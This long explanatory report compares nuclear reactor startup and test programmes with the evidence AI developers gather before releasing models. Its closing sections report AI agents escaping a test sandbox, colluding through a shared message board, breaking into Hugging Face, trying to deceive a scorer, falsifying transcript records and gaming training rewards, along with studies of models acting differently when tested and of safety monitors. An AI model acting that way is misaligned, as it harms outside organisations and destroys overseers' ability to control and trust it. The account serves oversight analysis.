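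Hermes should provide measurements of how pebbles move through the salt, how the salt affects steel and graphite, how much tritium (radioactive hydrogen) forms, and how well decay heat leaves through the vessel wall. Operators can add and remove pebbles while the reactor runs, so the mix of fresh and used fuel could become steady within Hermes's planned four-year life, providing rare evidence on an equilibrium core. Hermes would not show how the steel behaves over decades. The commercial reactors that Kairos has agreed to build for Google would produce about five times as much heat, so Hermes is too small to count as a prototype plant under NRC rules.

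Abilene Christian University received the construction permit for its one-megawatt molten salt reactor in September 2024. The university finished the research building in 2023, but it needs a separate operating licence before it can run the reactor. Liquid-fuelled reactors of up to one megawatt are legally classed as research reactors. A more powerful one would count as a testing facility, which needs a public hearing before construction.

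The university's sponsor, Natura Resources, wants to sell a molten salt reactor that generates 100 megawatts of electricity. The Abilene reactor can supply data on salt chemistry, the movement of fission gases, and how the liquid fuel responds to control rods and temperature. Because its power is so low, its steel would receive a much lower neutron dose than the commercial plant's. Neither Hermes nor the Abilene reactor had started by late November 2026.

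### Authorization by the Department of Energy

President Trump signed Executive Order 14301 on 23 May 2025, creating a faster route under the Department of Energy's authority. The goal was to bring at least three test reactors to criticality by 4 July 2026. In August 2025 the department chose 11 projects from 10 companies for its Reactor Pilot Program. The companies pay all their own costs.

According to Freedom Bunker, a private developer passes through five steps:

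1. The developer signs a partnership agreement with the department.
2. They make a nuclear safety design agreement, which settles the approach to safety.
3. The department approves a preliminary documented safety analysis.
4. It approves a final version, which describes how the finished reactor will operate safely.
5. It reviews whether the staff, procedures and equipment are ready.

In March 2026 Idaho National Laboratory's National Reactor Innovation Center opened a successor programme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad. The programme made its first selection, Deployable Energy's Unity, in April, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for third US reactor ahead of 4 July deadline* (2026). Unity went critical at the end of June.

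These steps can go quickly. Valar received final approval of its safety analysis on 23 April and reached criticality on 18 June, eight weeks later. Kairos waited about two years for permission to begin building Hermes. The comparison favors the department's process, because a reactor at almost no power holds little radioactive material and its safety analysis can be simpler. The comparison will be fairer once the department has authorized more reactors to run at full power.

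### The reactors of 2026

Most dates in the table come from Freedom Bunker. "Near zero" is the power at first criticality, and the second figure is the design's electrical output.

| Reactor | First critical in 2026 | Power | Fuel | Similarity to the commercial design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZiaCore, Los Alamos (Nevada) | April–May | Physics test | — | Laboratory experiment |
| Mark-0, Antares (Idaho) | 4 June | Near zero | TRISO | Core physics only; Antares has since dismantled it |
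| Ward 250, Valar (Utah) | 18 June | Near zero; 5 MW | TRISO | Complete system, but initial tests at up to 100 kW of heat |
| Unity, Deployable Energy (Idaho) | 30 June | Near zero; 1 MW | Rods from the existing supply chain | Full-scale core |
| Critical Test Reactor, Aalo (Idaho) | 4 July | Near zero; 10 MW | Low-enriched uranium dioxide | Full-scale core |
| Groves-1, Oklo (Texas) | 5 August | Physics test | — | Isotope reactor, not a power plant |
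| eVinci test, Westinghouse (Nevada) | 24 August | Near zero; 5 MW | TRISO in the commercial design | One-fifth scale |
| MARVEL, Idaho National Laboratory | Expected in December | 85 kW of heat | TRIGA, a research reactor fuel | Laboratory test platform |
| Kaleidos, Radiant (Idaho) | Awaiting startup | 1 MW | TRISO | Same model as the product |
| Last Energy pilot (Texas) | Awaiting startup | 20 MW in the commercial version | Standard low-enriched uranium | Same full-scale core |

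Whether the order's goal was met by 4 July depends on how one reads it. Four reactors had gone critical by then, but one of them, Unity, belonged to the Launch Pad rather than the pilot programme. The pilot was also supposed to place reactors outside the national laboratories, and Ward 250 was the first to meet that condition, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Antares and Deployable Energy ran their tests at Idaho National Laboratory, and Aalo built on a plot at its border, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline*.

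Of the privately developed test reactors, Oklo's Groves-1 has the least in common with its company's main product. Groves-1 is for testing isotope production, whereas the planned Aurora plant is a fast reactor for generating electricity. The department cleared Groves-1 for unrestricted operation in November, according to an Oklo post reproduced in Scenari Economici's *Lo schiaffo dell'atomo* (2026). Oklo expects to use it to test equipment and train operators, which could help Aurora but wouldn't provide much evidence about Aurora's core.

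Three reactors were preparing to start at the end of November. *Safety Checks Approved for MARVEL Reactor* (gHale, 2026) reports that MARVEL's coolant system reached Idaho in mid-September. The department has approved a "dry" criticality without coolant as the first test, so MARVEL will also begin as a physics experiment.

World Nuclear News' *TRISO fuel delivered for Kaleidos reactor experiment* (2026) reported that Radiant's first fuel arrived in the summer, for testing at full power and temperature. In late October the department approved Radiant's safety analysis, the first in the industry to cover full-power operation. Radiant's Kaleidos reactor was in its readiness review in November.

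The department approved Last Energy's analysis on 7 October, but the company has given no startup date, according to The Vanguard USA. World Nuclear News calls the pilot the PWR-5, and the commercial plant is the PWR-20. If the numbers refer to electrical output in megawatts, the pilot would run the commercial core at about a quarter of its power, and its fuel rods would operate under much milder conditions.

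### What supporters and critics can claim

A zero-power test like Mark-0's provides evidence on only one of the three safety functions, control of the chain reaction, and only under easy conditions. Mark-0 had almost no heat to remove and hardly any fission products to confine. The Department of Energy therefore went well beyond the evidence when it wrote, on the day Mark-0 went critical, that the test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely." The same statement acknowledged that Antares would need further tests and an NRC licence before selling reactors.

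Aalo made the narrower claim that criticality had validated its supply chain, reactor physics, control systems and fuelling procedures at commercial scale, according to Rigzone's *4 US Advanced Nuclear Reactors Successfully Demonstrated, DOE Says*. This is plausible because Aalo had built and loaded a full-size core, although controls that work at near-zero power have not yet been tested under rapid temperature changes.

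The best argument for the programme is about construction, not safety. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* argues that building a prototype exposes parts that don't fit, assembly steps that don't work and suppliers who miss their tolerances, while these problems are still cheap to fix. It blames past troubles on developers who went straight from designs to commercial plants, and says the programme moves reactors from level 3 to level 5 or 6 on NASA's nine-level scale of technology readiness.

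The first part of this argument is convincing, since Fermi 1 had shown how much damage a badly attached part can do. The claim about readiness is premature for most of the seven, because readiness levels 5 and 6 require tests in a relevant environment, which for a power reactor includes heat and radiation. Ward 250 and Kaleidos could meet that requirement by running at substantial power.

Critics worry about the schedule and about who reviews the designs. In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the technology industry, Guerra and Khlaaf warned that fast-track programmes, driven partly by the electricity demand of data centres, put undue pressure on regulators and reduce their independence. They wrote before any of these reactors started, and nothing reported since amounts to an accident. But starting seven reactors at almost no power is a poor test of their warning,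 because most of the ways a reactor can fail require heat. The larger decisions, on commercial licences, are also still to come.

The deadline seems to have influenced what developers tested. According to POWER, Valar said in May that its target for 4 July was power operation, which it called "a massive leap in capability and complexity". By 18 June it had achieved only zero-power criticality, which was what the order required. Aalo had planned to start Aalo-X in early 2027 and met the deadline with a separate zero-power reactor. Neither choice was unsafe, and a physics test is a sensible first step, but a deadline for criticality encourages developers to run a test that addresses the easiest safety question.

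The information made public so far also makes independent checking difficult. In its announcements for Mark-0 and Ward 250, the department celebrates the speed of the work but doesn't report how far the measurements differed from the predictions, which a reviewer would most want to know. The developers may well give those figures to the NRC, which can now consider them when it reviews a commercial application. The department is in an awkward position because it authorizes the reactors, promotes the programme and announces the results.

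Kaleidos will be a better test of both sides' claims, because Radiant plans to test the model it intends to sell and to run it at full power. The US Army has offered up to $750 million to develop and deploy 15 of the reactors, and the data centre company Equinix has agreed to buy 20, according to Dir.bg's *САЩ подготвят масово производство на преносими ядрени микрореактори*. The first deliveries are due in 2028. If Radiant stops the test reactor in Idaho after the planned 60 days, its customers' reactors will soon have run for longer than the only one it has tested, and any problem that takes a year to develop will appear first at a customer's site.

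## How is the first unit brought up to full power?

Testing the first commercial unit gives its buyer one more round of evidence. Operators test each system, load the fuel, start the chain reaction and raise the power in steps over several months. The NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), or Regulatory Guide 1.68, describes a programme that the agency's staff will accept, though a company may propose a different one. The guide covers only water-cooled plants, so the developer of a sodium-cooled reactor would have to adapt it. The 2013 edition is still current, though NRC staff marked it for revision in 2023.

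### From an empty vessel to 5% power

The first tests take place without fuel. Workers pump cold water through the reactor to check for leaks, as Georgia Power did at Vogtle 3, an AP1000 in Georgia, according to World Nuclear News' *US AP1000 reactor passes pre-commissioning test*. Running the coolant pumps then heats the water to operating temperature, and operators test the valves, heat exchangers and emergency systems. A fault at this stage causes delay but cannot release radioactive material from the core. Companies have typically allowed at least nine months for these tests and three for everything after fuel loading.

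Under a combined licence, the company must first show that it built what the licence describes. The NRC then decides whether the plant may operate, before any fuel is loaded. Vogtle 3 was the first US reactor to reach this point, according to Power Magazine's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC’s Approval to Begin Operation*.

While workers load the fuel, detectors count neutrons continuously, because even a core that cannot sustain a chain reaction multiplies the neutrons it receives from a source. If each neutron leads to k others on average, one source neutron produces a total of

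1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

This is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9 and 20 when k is 0.95. Each time the count doubles, the core has covered half the remaining distance to criticality, so operators can tell when criticality is near. The NRC advises them to predict the core's reactivity beforehand and decide what they will do if the measurements differ from the prediction. A senior licensed operator with no other duties should supervise the loading.

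Operators then drop the control rods and time them, in hot and cold water, with and without flow. They repeat the test for any rod whose time is more than two standard deviations from the average. In a plant with 50 rods, two or three would fall outside that range by chance, so one odd result doesn't prove a fault.

To reach first criticality, when the chain reaction first sustains itself, operators withdraw the control rods or dilute the boron in the water. Power should take at least about 70 seconds to grow tenfold. They then stay below about 5% of full power while they measure how strongly the rods absorb neutrons and how the chain reaction responds to warmer water. A map of the neutrons across the core can reveal a fuel assembly in the wrong place. The company must also confirm that the rods can keep the reactor off even if the strongest one is stuck outside the core. SL-1 would have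 failed that check because withdrawing its central rod alone could start the reactor.

### Holding at 25%, 50% and 75%

In a pressurized-water reactor, operators should pause the increase in power at about 25%, 50% and 75% of full power. At each level they measure how reactivity changes with power, how the heat is distributed across the core and how close the hottest fuel rods are to their limits. They also check the steam and feedwater systems, the water chemistry and the instruments that calculate the reactor's power.

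Some tests deliberately disturb the plant. At 10–20% power, operators disconnect the turbine and all outside electricity simultaneously. At 50%, they fully insert one powerful control rod, then return it to its place. At 100%, they trip the turbine, cut the plant off from the grid and stop coolant pumps. The tests follow this order because the plant's safety should never depend entirely on untested equipment.

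Engineers predict each result from the plant's expected condition instead of the pessimistic assumptions in the accident analysis. A plant would nearly always do better than a pessimistic prediction, so that result would show little about the code's accuracy.

Each test procedure sets its own acceptance criteria, which have to allow for uncertainties in the accident calculations. The guide sets no single limit for stopping the ascent. Before going further, the test team also considers any unexpected disturbance, irregularity in the core, instability or high radiation reading. The guide's advice for boiling-water reactors is that operators must reduce power and recalculate the loads before continuing if measurements suggest that the steam dryer, which removes droplets from the steam, might reach its structural limits.

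The company designates people to approve each step. NRC staff inspect the tests, but at Vogtle the owner only had to notify the agency that it had successfully completed a stage before starting the next. The people who know the plant best therefore make the decision, but their employer loses money during a delay. An AP1000 held at half power for a week loses about 94,000 megawatt-hours of output, worth nearly $3 million at $30 per megawatt-hour. A hold is useful only if the reviewers are willing to extend it when they can't explain a reading. Fermi 1's operators raised power in steps and noticed abnormal temperatures, but they continued and part of the fuel melted.

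### Tests that only the first AP1000s needed

Westinghouse's AP1000 documents add nine special tests to this programme, seven for the first plant only and two for the first three plants.

| Test | What it examines | Plants | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuelling water tank heat-up | How heat from the passive heat exchanger spreads through the tank | First | Before fuel |
| Reactor internals | Vibration caused by the coolant flow | First | Before fuel |
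| Pressurizer pipe | Layers of hot and cold water in the pipe to the tank that controls pressure | First | Before fuel |
| Core makeup tanks | Hot water displacing the cold water in the tanks | First three | Before fuel |
| Venting | Release of steam through the valves that lower the pressure | First three | Before fuel |
| Passive heat exchanger | Heat removal by natural circulation | First | Low power |
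| Steam generators | Heat removal by natural circulation | First | Low power |
| Control rods out of position | Whether the instruments detect it | First | Rising power |
| Load following | Response to changing demand for electricity | First | Rising power |

Later units do not have to repeat these tests because the physical processes they examine should be the same in every copy of the design. Each unit still needs its own tests for manufacturing and installation faults, which can differ from plant to plant. Three successes out of three would not show statistically that failures are rare, since the failure rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. The results are still useful because engineers can compare detailed measurements with a prediction.

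Southern Nuclear, which runs Vogtle, described the tank test in its 2018 *Request for License Amendment* to the NRC. Operators heated the reactor's water, stopped the coolant pumps and let natural circulation carry the heat through the exchanger into the refuelling water tank. Temporary thermometers at matching heights around the tank recorded how the warm water spread. The exchanger had to remove at least 52 megawatts with water entering at 271°C and the tank at 27°C. That is about 1.5% of the reactor's full power, or roughly its decay heat within an hour of shutdown. Analysts adjusted the accident code's prediction to the test's temperatures, and the exchanger had to at least match it. At Vogtle, operators would still measure the exchanger's performance on each unit, but without the extra thermometers in the tank.

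In the vibration test, the pumps had to run until every critical part inside the vessel had vibrated at least a million times. For a part that vibrates five times a second, that takes about 56 hours. Engineers inspected the parts before and after, and in their final report on Sanmen 1 in China, the first AP1000, they called for no changes.

### From Sanmen and Haiyang to Vogtle

All nine tests succeeded at Sanmen 1, and the two tests for the first three plants also succeeded at Sanmen 2 and Haiyang 1, according to MDEP's *Lessons Learnt from Implementation of the Common Position on FPOT for AP1000* (2021). MDEP is the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme, in which regulators compare their reviews of new designs. The special tests took time, and the OECD NEA reports that the first three AP1000s needed an extra cycle of heating and cooling before fuel loading, while later units should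 need only one. Sanmen 1 began commercial operation in September 2018, and Haiyang 1 completed a 168-hour run at full power the next month, according to Power Magazine's *Now Two AP1000 Reactors in Commercial Operation, Vogtle Makes Progress Too*.

Southern Nuclear had intended to repeat the tests at Vogtle 3 and 4, but in four requests from August 2018 onwards it asked the NRC to accept the Chinese results instead. The NRC had approved all four by January 2020.

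Southern Nuclear had a strong case because Westinghouse had designed all the plants. Westinghouse also wrote the test specifications for the Chinese plants, had engineers on site and analysed the results. Southern Nuclear compared China's quality assurance rules with the NRC's, and looked for any design change at one site that might affect a test. Its staff watched some of the tests, including startup tests from the control room at Sanmen 1. *Audit Report for Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Units 3 and 4* (Rankin, 2019) describes how NRC reviewers then went through the records. When they asked about instruments found to be out of calibration at Haiyang, Southern Nuclear answered that the tests it wanted to use had not relied on them.

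The reviewers also examined an odd reading from the control rod test at Sanmen 1. Operators moved a rod out of line with its group at 30–50% power, and a detector outside the vessel showed a smaller total current at the end than at the start. Westinghouse judged the response acceptable, and the NRC agreed.

MDEP had earlier agreed on 21 conditions for transferring such results between plants, and three were not met. No independent panel of experts oversaw the tests, Westinghouse made no formal statement that later units could skip them, and nobody considered what Vogtle's operators would lose by not running them. Southern Nuclear had also asked for credit so late that neither it nor the NRC could witness every test. MDEP concluded that the unmet conditions weren't necessary and proposed loosening several of them. It noted that "it always costs less not to do the test", an incentive that would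 have made an outside opinion useful. The NRC was one of the three regulators behind this assessment, so it was partly judging its own decision. The public copy of Southern Nuclear's request omits the measured results, so outsiders can't check them.

The decision still looks reasonable for these nine tests, because heat should spread the same way through tanks of the same design in Georgia and China. Vogtle 3 entered commercial operation in 2023, and by 2026 Westinghouse had made Vogtle 4 the reference plant for new AP1000s, according to Power Magazine.

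### Switching off the cooling at Shidao Bay

The HTR-PM at Shidao Bay in China has two helium-cooled reactors that drive one turbine. Each core is a bed of about 420,000 pebbles containing TRISO fuel. In August and September 2023, before the plant entered commercial service, engineers from Tsinghua University switched off the cooling to each reactor in turn, according to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*.

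With each reactor producing 200 megawatts of heat, the engineers cut power to the blower that circulates the helium and the pump that feeds water to the steam generator. They also isolated the steam generator so it could not remove heat, and the reactor shut down automatically, as GRS's *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant* explains. Decay heat had to travel through the pebbles and graphite to the vessel wall, and then to a passive cooling system in the surrounding cavity. An hour after a long run at 200 megawatts, decay heat would be about 2 megawatts.

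Duckett reports in *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test* that temperatures rose to around 900°C, then fell and levelled off during 50 hours of monitoring. The safety limit for the fuel is 1,620°C, so the margin is wide, but it may not be exactly 720°C because Duckett does not say where the 900°C was measured. The hottest fuel temperature in such a test is usually calculated, because the pebbles move through the core during operation and are hard to fit with thermometers.

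It is also unclear whether 200 megawatts was full power. Power Magazine lists each reactor at 200 megawatts, while GRS lists 250. The core is about 3 metres wide and 11 metres high, so at the published power density of 3.2 megawatts per cubic metre it would produce about 250 megawatts. If 250 megawatts is the design power, the tests started at 80% of full power, with about a fifth less decay heat than after a shutdown from full power.

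Even so, the Shidao Bay tests provided evidence that calculation could not. Earlier evidence came from much smaller reactors, Germany's 46-megawatt AVR and China's 10-megawatt HTR-10. As in a fuel pin, the temperature difference between the centre and the edge of a core grows with the square of its width, so a core twice as wide is much harder to cool from outside. How well a pebble bed conducts heat depends on how the pebbles touch, how they radiate heat to each other and how the gas moves between them. The tests included all of these effects together in a core of commercial size.

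But the tests were less demanding than the worst accident would be, because the helium, which helps move heat, stayed in the reactor under controlled pressure. *Testing the feasibility of multi-module HTR NPP* (Dong, 2025), an article from the Tsinghua institute that ran the tests, calls them "loss-of-coolant" tests, although the helium coolant stayed in and only the cooling was lost. GRS says simple calculations show that passive cooling would still be enough without the helium, but the tests didn't check those calculations directly.

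The control rods also went in, so the tests did not establish whether the reactor would shut itself down without them. Japan's HTTR, a 30-megawatt gas-cooled reactor, has supplied evidence on that point. Its operators stopped all the helium circulators at full power while simulating a failure of the control rods, and the power fell and settled at about 1.2%. Neither plant let air or water into a hot core, and the lack of such tests is still the main gap in the evidence on TRISO fuel. GRS therefore objects to calling the HTR-PM an inherently safe reactor and prefers to say that it has inherently safe characteristics, since the design rules out some accidents but not others.

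An American developer of a gas-cooled reactor could cite the HTR-PM as experience under section 50.43(e), but would have a harder time than Southern Nuclear did. Vogtle had the same design and designer as Sanmen, whereas an American gas-cooled reactor would differ from the HTR-PM in its fuel and dimensions. The developer would need enough of the Chinese measurements to check its own code.

### Accidents that operators don't stage

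The NRC advises against startup tests that the company has not analysed or that go beyond the conditions assumed in the plant's accident analysis. Such tests can be dangerous. The Chernobyl accident began during a test that the operators ran at about 200 megawatts of heat, although the plan called for at least 700.

The rule permits disturbances that a plant should expect during its life, such as losing the turbine. For rarer and more dangerous events, operators run a mild imitation. At Sanmen 1, part of the control rod test imitated a rod shooting out of the core. A real ejection would take about a tenth of a second and cause a surge of power, but the operators moved the rod slowly and adjusted the boron to keep the power steady. They learned how the heat is distributed with a rod out of place, but the surge itself is still known only from calculation.

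Startup tests also use a new core, so they cannot provide the data on equilibrium core conditions that section 50.43(e) mentions. Repairs are easier at this stage because the plant holds little radioactive material, but the passive systems have less decay heat to remove than they would with an equilibrium core.

The AP1000's nine special tests check the heat exchanger, the makeup tanks and the venting valves one at a time. In a real leak, these would have to work in sequence while the reactor lost water. No owner will cut a coolant pipe in a finished plant to test this, so engineers have seen the whole sequence only in test rigs. The largest rig, ROSA, has one-thirtieth of the volume of the AP600, which is itself smaller than the AP1000.

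## What evidence do AI developers offer before release, and how does it compare?

Companies that develop the most capable AI models have a problem similar to a reactor developer's, because a new model may have abilities that no earlier one had. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns by adjusting billions of numbers to fit huge amounts of text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, software scores the model's attempts at tasks and strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Engineers can't tell what a model can do by inspecting the numbers inside it, so they have to test it. Many tests now involve agents, which are models that use tools such as a command line over many steps without a person directing each one.

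The companies mostly write their own rules for acting on the results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous ability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. Like section 50.43(e), the framework sets no numerical threshold for what is sufficient.

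### Testing one dangerous ability

The closest match to a separate-effects test is an evaluation of a single dangerous ability, such as breaking into software. OpenAI uses ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI runs these tests without the filters that block hacking requests in its products, to measure the most a model can do. Before July 2026, its models had together solved 700 of the tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

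A score like this is a lower limit on what the model can do. An agent that fails a task may lack the skill, or it may have had too little time. The task may also be impossible, because some of the weaknesses listed in ExploitGym turned out not to be exploitable. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model is not dangerous.

Another difference is that an AI model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, whereas a fuel pin swells by the same amount whether or not anyone is measuring it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it was probably in a test, and the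 researchers found that this recognition made covert actions rarer. The rate in real use could therefore be higher than 0.4%.

OpenAI now recommends that developers track how often a model recognizes that it is being tested and set a level at which they stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It also advises them to hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the software that scores it, because training could otherwise reward the model for leaving out incriminating thoughts.

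### Long tasks and complete systems

The AI counterpart of an integral test is a long task in which an agent has to combine several skills. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses simulated computer networks called cyber ranges, where an agent must break in and then move from machine to machine. METR, a non-profit research group, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so for a model beyond that point the tests give little more than a lower limit. A reactor test rig stays useful as long as the design does not change, but AI models can become too capable for a set of tests within months.

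Customers also never use a model on its own. OpenAI's products add standing instructions and software that controls which tools the model can use, and a second model can review risky actions. After the July breach described below, OpenAI measured how often agents working on ExploitGym tried to compromise computers outside their task. With the products' instructions and software, agents did so less than 1% as often as in the plainer set-up OpenAI uses for research, a difference that testing the model alone could not have shown.

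OpenAI calls the result preliminary, and it designed the test after seeing the failure. The number of agents that misbehave also depends on the starting rate. If half the agents in the plain set-up misbehaved, 1% of that rate would be 5 in 1,000, or 100 in a batch of 20,000.

### Extrapolating from a smaller model

In August 2026, OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested models at smaller scale. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company wanted to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the models behaved as intended, but it does not say what result would be good enough. OpenAI kept the run on hold until 28 August, according to its later statement *Path to Astra*.

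This resembles an experiment on a scaled rig, but without the theory that connects the rig to the plant. Engineers can calculate that water in a quarter-height loop should flow at half the speed it would in the full-height plant. Nobody has a comparable formula for how often a model trained with ten times as much computing power will cheat or break into other machines. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the relationship between computing power and performance is not well understood and that new abilities can surprise even developers.

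AI companies test a model again whenever it has grown by a certain factor. Hastings-Woodhouse reported in 2025 that OpenAI did so at every doubling of effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in algorithms. Anthropic used a factor of four, and Google DeepMind a factor of six. If effective compute grew 16-fold, OpenAI's rule would call for four rounds of tests, Anthropic's for two and Google DeepMind's for one. These rules limit how much a model can grow without testing, but they do not help predict the results of the next test. Analysts of AI models therefore have nothing like the allowance for scale in a reactor calculation.

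### How a test led to the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents taking the ExploitGym test broke out of OpenAI's test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, without internet access, but the agents could install software from a shared internal server that could reach the internet.

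OpenAI had several warnings before the breach.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for each other on the server during training | — |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | One team noticed the notes and the internet access around this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | Staff traced an alert to the test, but the on-call team advised that it did not have to stop |
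| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Took the server offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Found new ways to leave notes and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the breach |
| 17 July | — | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach it had just announced affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert, stopped the test and linked its agents to Hugging Face |

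As at SL-1, people inside the organization saw warning signs while the system kept running. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the notes.

At OpenAI's invitation, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some noted in their reasoning that the company was outside the scope of their task but went ahead anyway. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code.

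The agents didn't need to do any of this to pass, because within hours of setting up their message board they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym and worked on the assumption that the scorer would also check how they had found the flag, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do. They spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

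Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. It received a high score, which made such behaviour more likely.

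The breach also raised doubts about the test records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it checked by making one command look like another, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitoring systems use. A thermocouple in a reactor test rig can also give false readings, but through failure or drift rather than an attempt to pass the test.

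Other developers have had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests since April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

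Reactor engineers avoid most of the danger of testing by using electrically heated rigs, which cannot release fission products. AI developers can have an agent attack a fake network, but the agent has to be as capable as the one under study, so the test still involves the hazard.

### What the record of earlier models is worth

For AI, the closest equivalent to a reactor's operating experience is the record of models already in use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes other deployed models, monitoring after release and incident investigations among the evidence for its risk assessments. A popular chatbot handles 30,000 conversations in well under an hour, and if none of them failed, that would support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000. However, someone has to recognize the failures, and a failure in a conversation is harder to recognize than a pump that does not start.

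But the commercial record applies only to the set-up that produced it. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 with filters and standing instructions. In the July tests, GPT-5.6 agents without those protections used the message board, and one ran its own code on a Hugging Face server. A clean commercial record would not have been enough to predict this. The record is also weaker evidence about the next model, because further training can change behaviour, much as a correction to a protection program can add a new fault.

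Counting trials also misleads when agents can influence each other. Suppose tests of isolated agents had shown that one in 1,000 would attack an outside company. A batch of 1,200 should then contain one or two attackers. But once the agents shared a message board, one agent's plan could reach all the others, and about 700 joined in. This was a common-cause failure, even though each agent had its own computer and task.

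OpenAI's records contained useful experience that nobody had analysed in time. After the breach, the company searched the reasoning from one of the research model's training runs and found that serious cases of unauthorized communication between agents had risen sharply during the run.

### Restricted internal use and staged release

The AI equivalent of a prototype reactor with extra safeguards is limited use inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes one such trial. Staff used a model trained for long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring that follows a whole task, then restored limited access. Peach Bottom's engineers did much the same with their first load of fuel.

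A prototype reactor can be built far from towns, but an AI model used inside the company that built it works close to that company's most valuable systems. OpenAI's employees can give such a model access to the internet, their messaging system and the company's code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warned that there appeared to be no rules for internal use and that companies might never release some of their most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has since introduced a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers.

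Releasing an AI model in stages is comparable to raising a reactor's power in steps. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its Astra models might have Critical hacking ability, and it paused much of the work on them until it could meet stricter security requirements. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organizations on 3 September and planned to extend access to paying customers over the following days. It later held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

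Releasing an AI model in stages is only loosely comparable to raising a reactor's power in stages. A reactor at 25% power produces a quarter of its full heat, but a model in its first week of release has all its abilities. The stages limit how many people can use the model and what it can access. If one user in 10,000 would try a particular kind of misuse, a release to 100 users has a 1% chance of including such a person, while a release to 100,000 would include about ten. A small first stage reduces harm, but developers may learn little from it about rare misuse.

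OpenAI's rule for stopping is more specific than the NRC's startup guide, which sets no single limit. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers.

OpenAI tested its new monitoring on recordings of the July activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the system after studying the incident, so the test is like checking a reactor code against data from the same rig that engineers used to adjust it.

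A real escape in September was a better test of the monitoring. During a training run, a model used a network configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The monitoring worked on a previously unseen incident, but the barrier failed again, two months after the Hugging Face breach.

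### How independent the outside reviewers are

Tests by METR and the UK AI Security Institute are the nearest equivalent to the NRC's own tests of the AP600, but both organizations depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model.

For the Hugging Face review, METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. That is much more than outsiders normally see, and METR credits OpenAI with expanding access when the team asked for more. But there was so much material that the team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

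OpenAI decided which dates METR's review covered. The review excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published text, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

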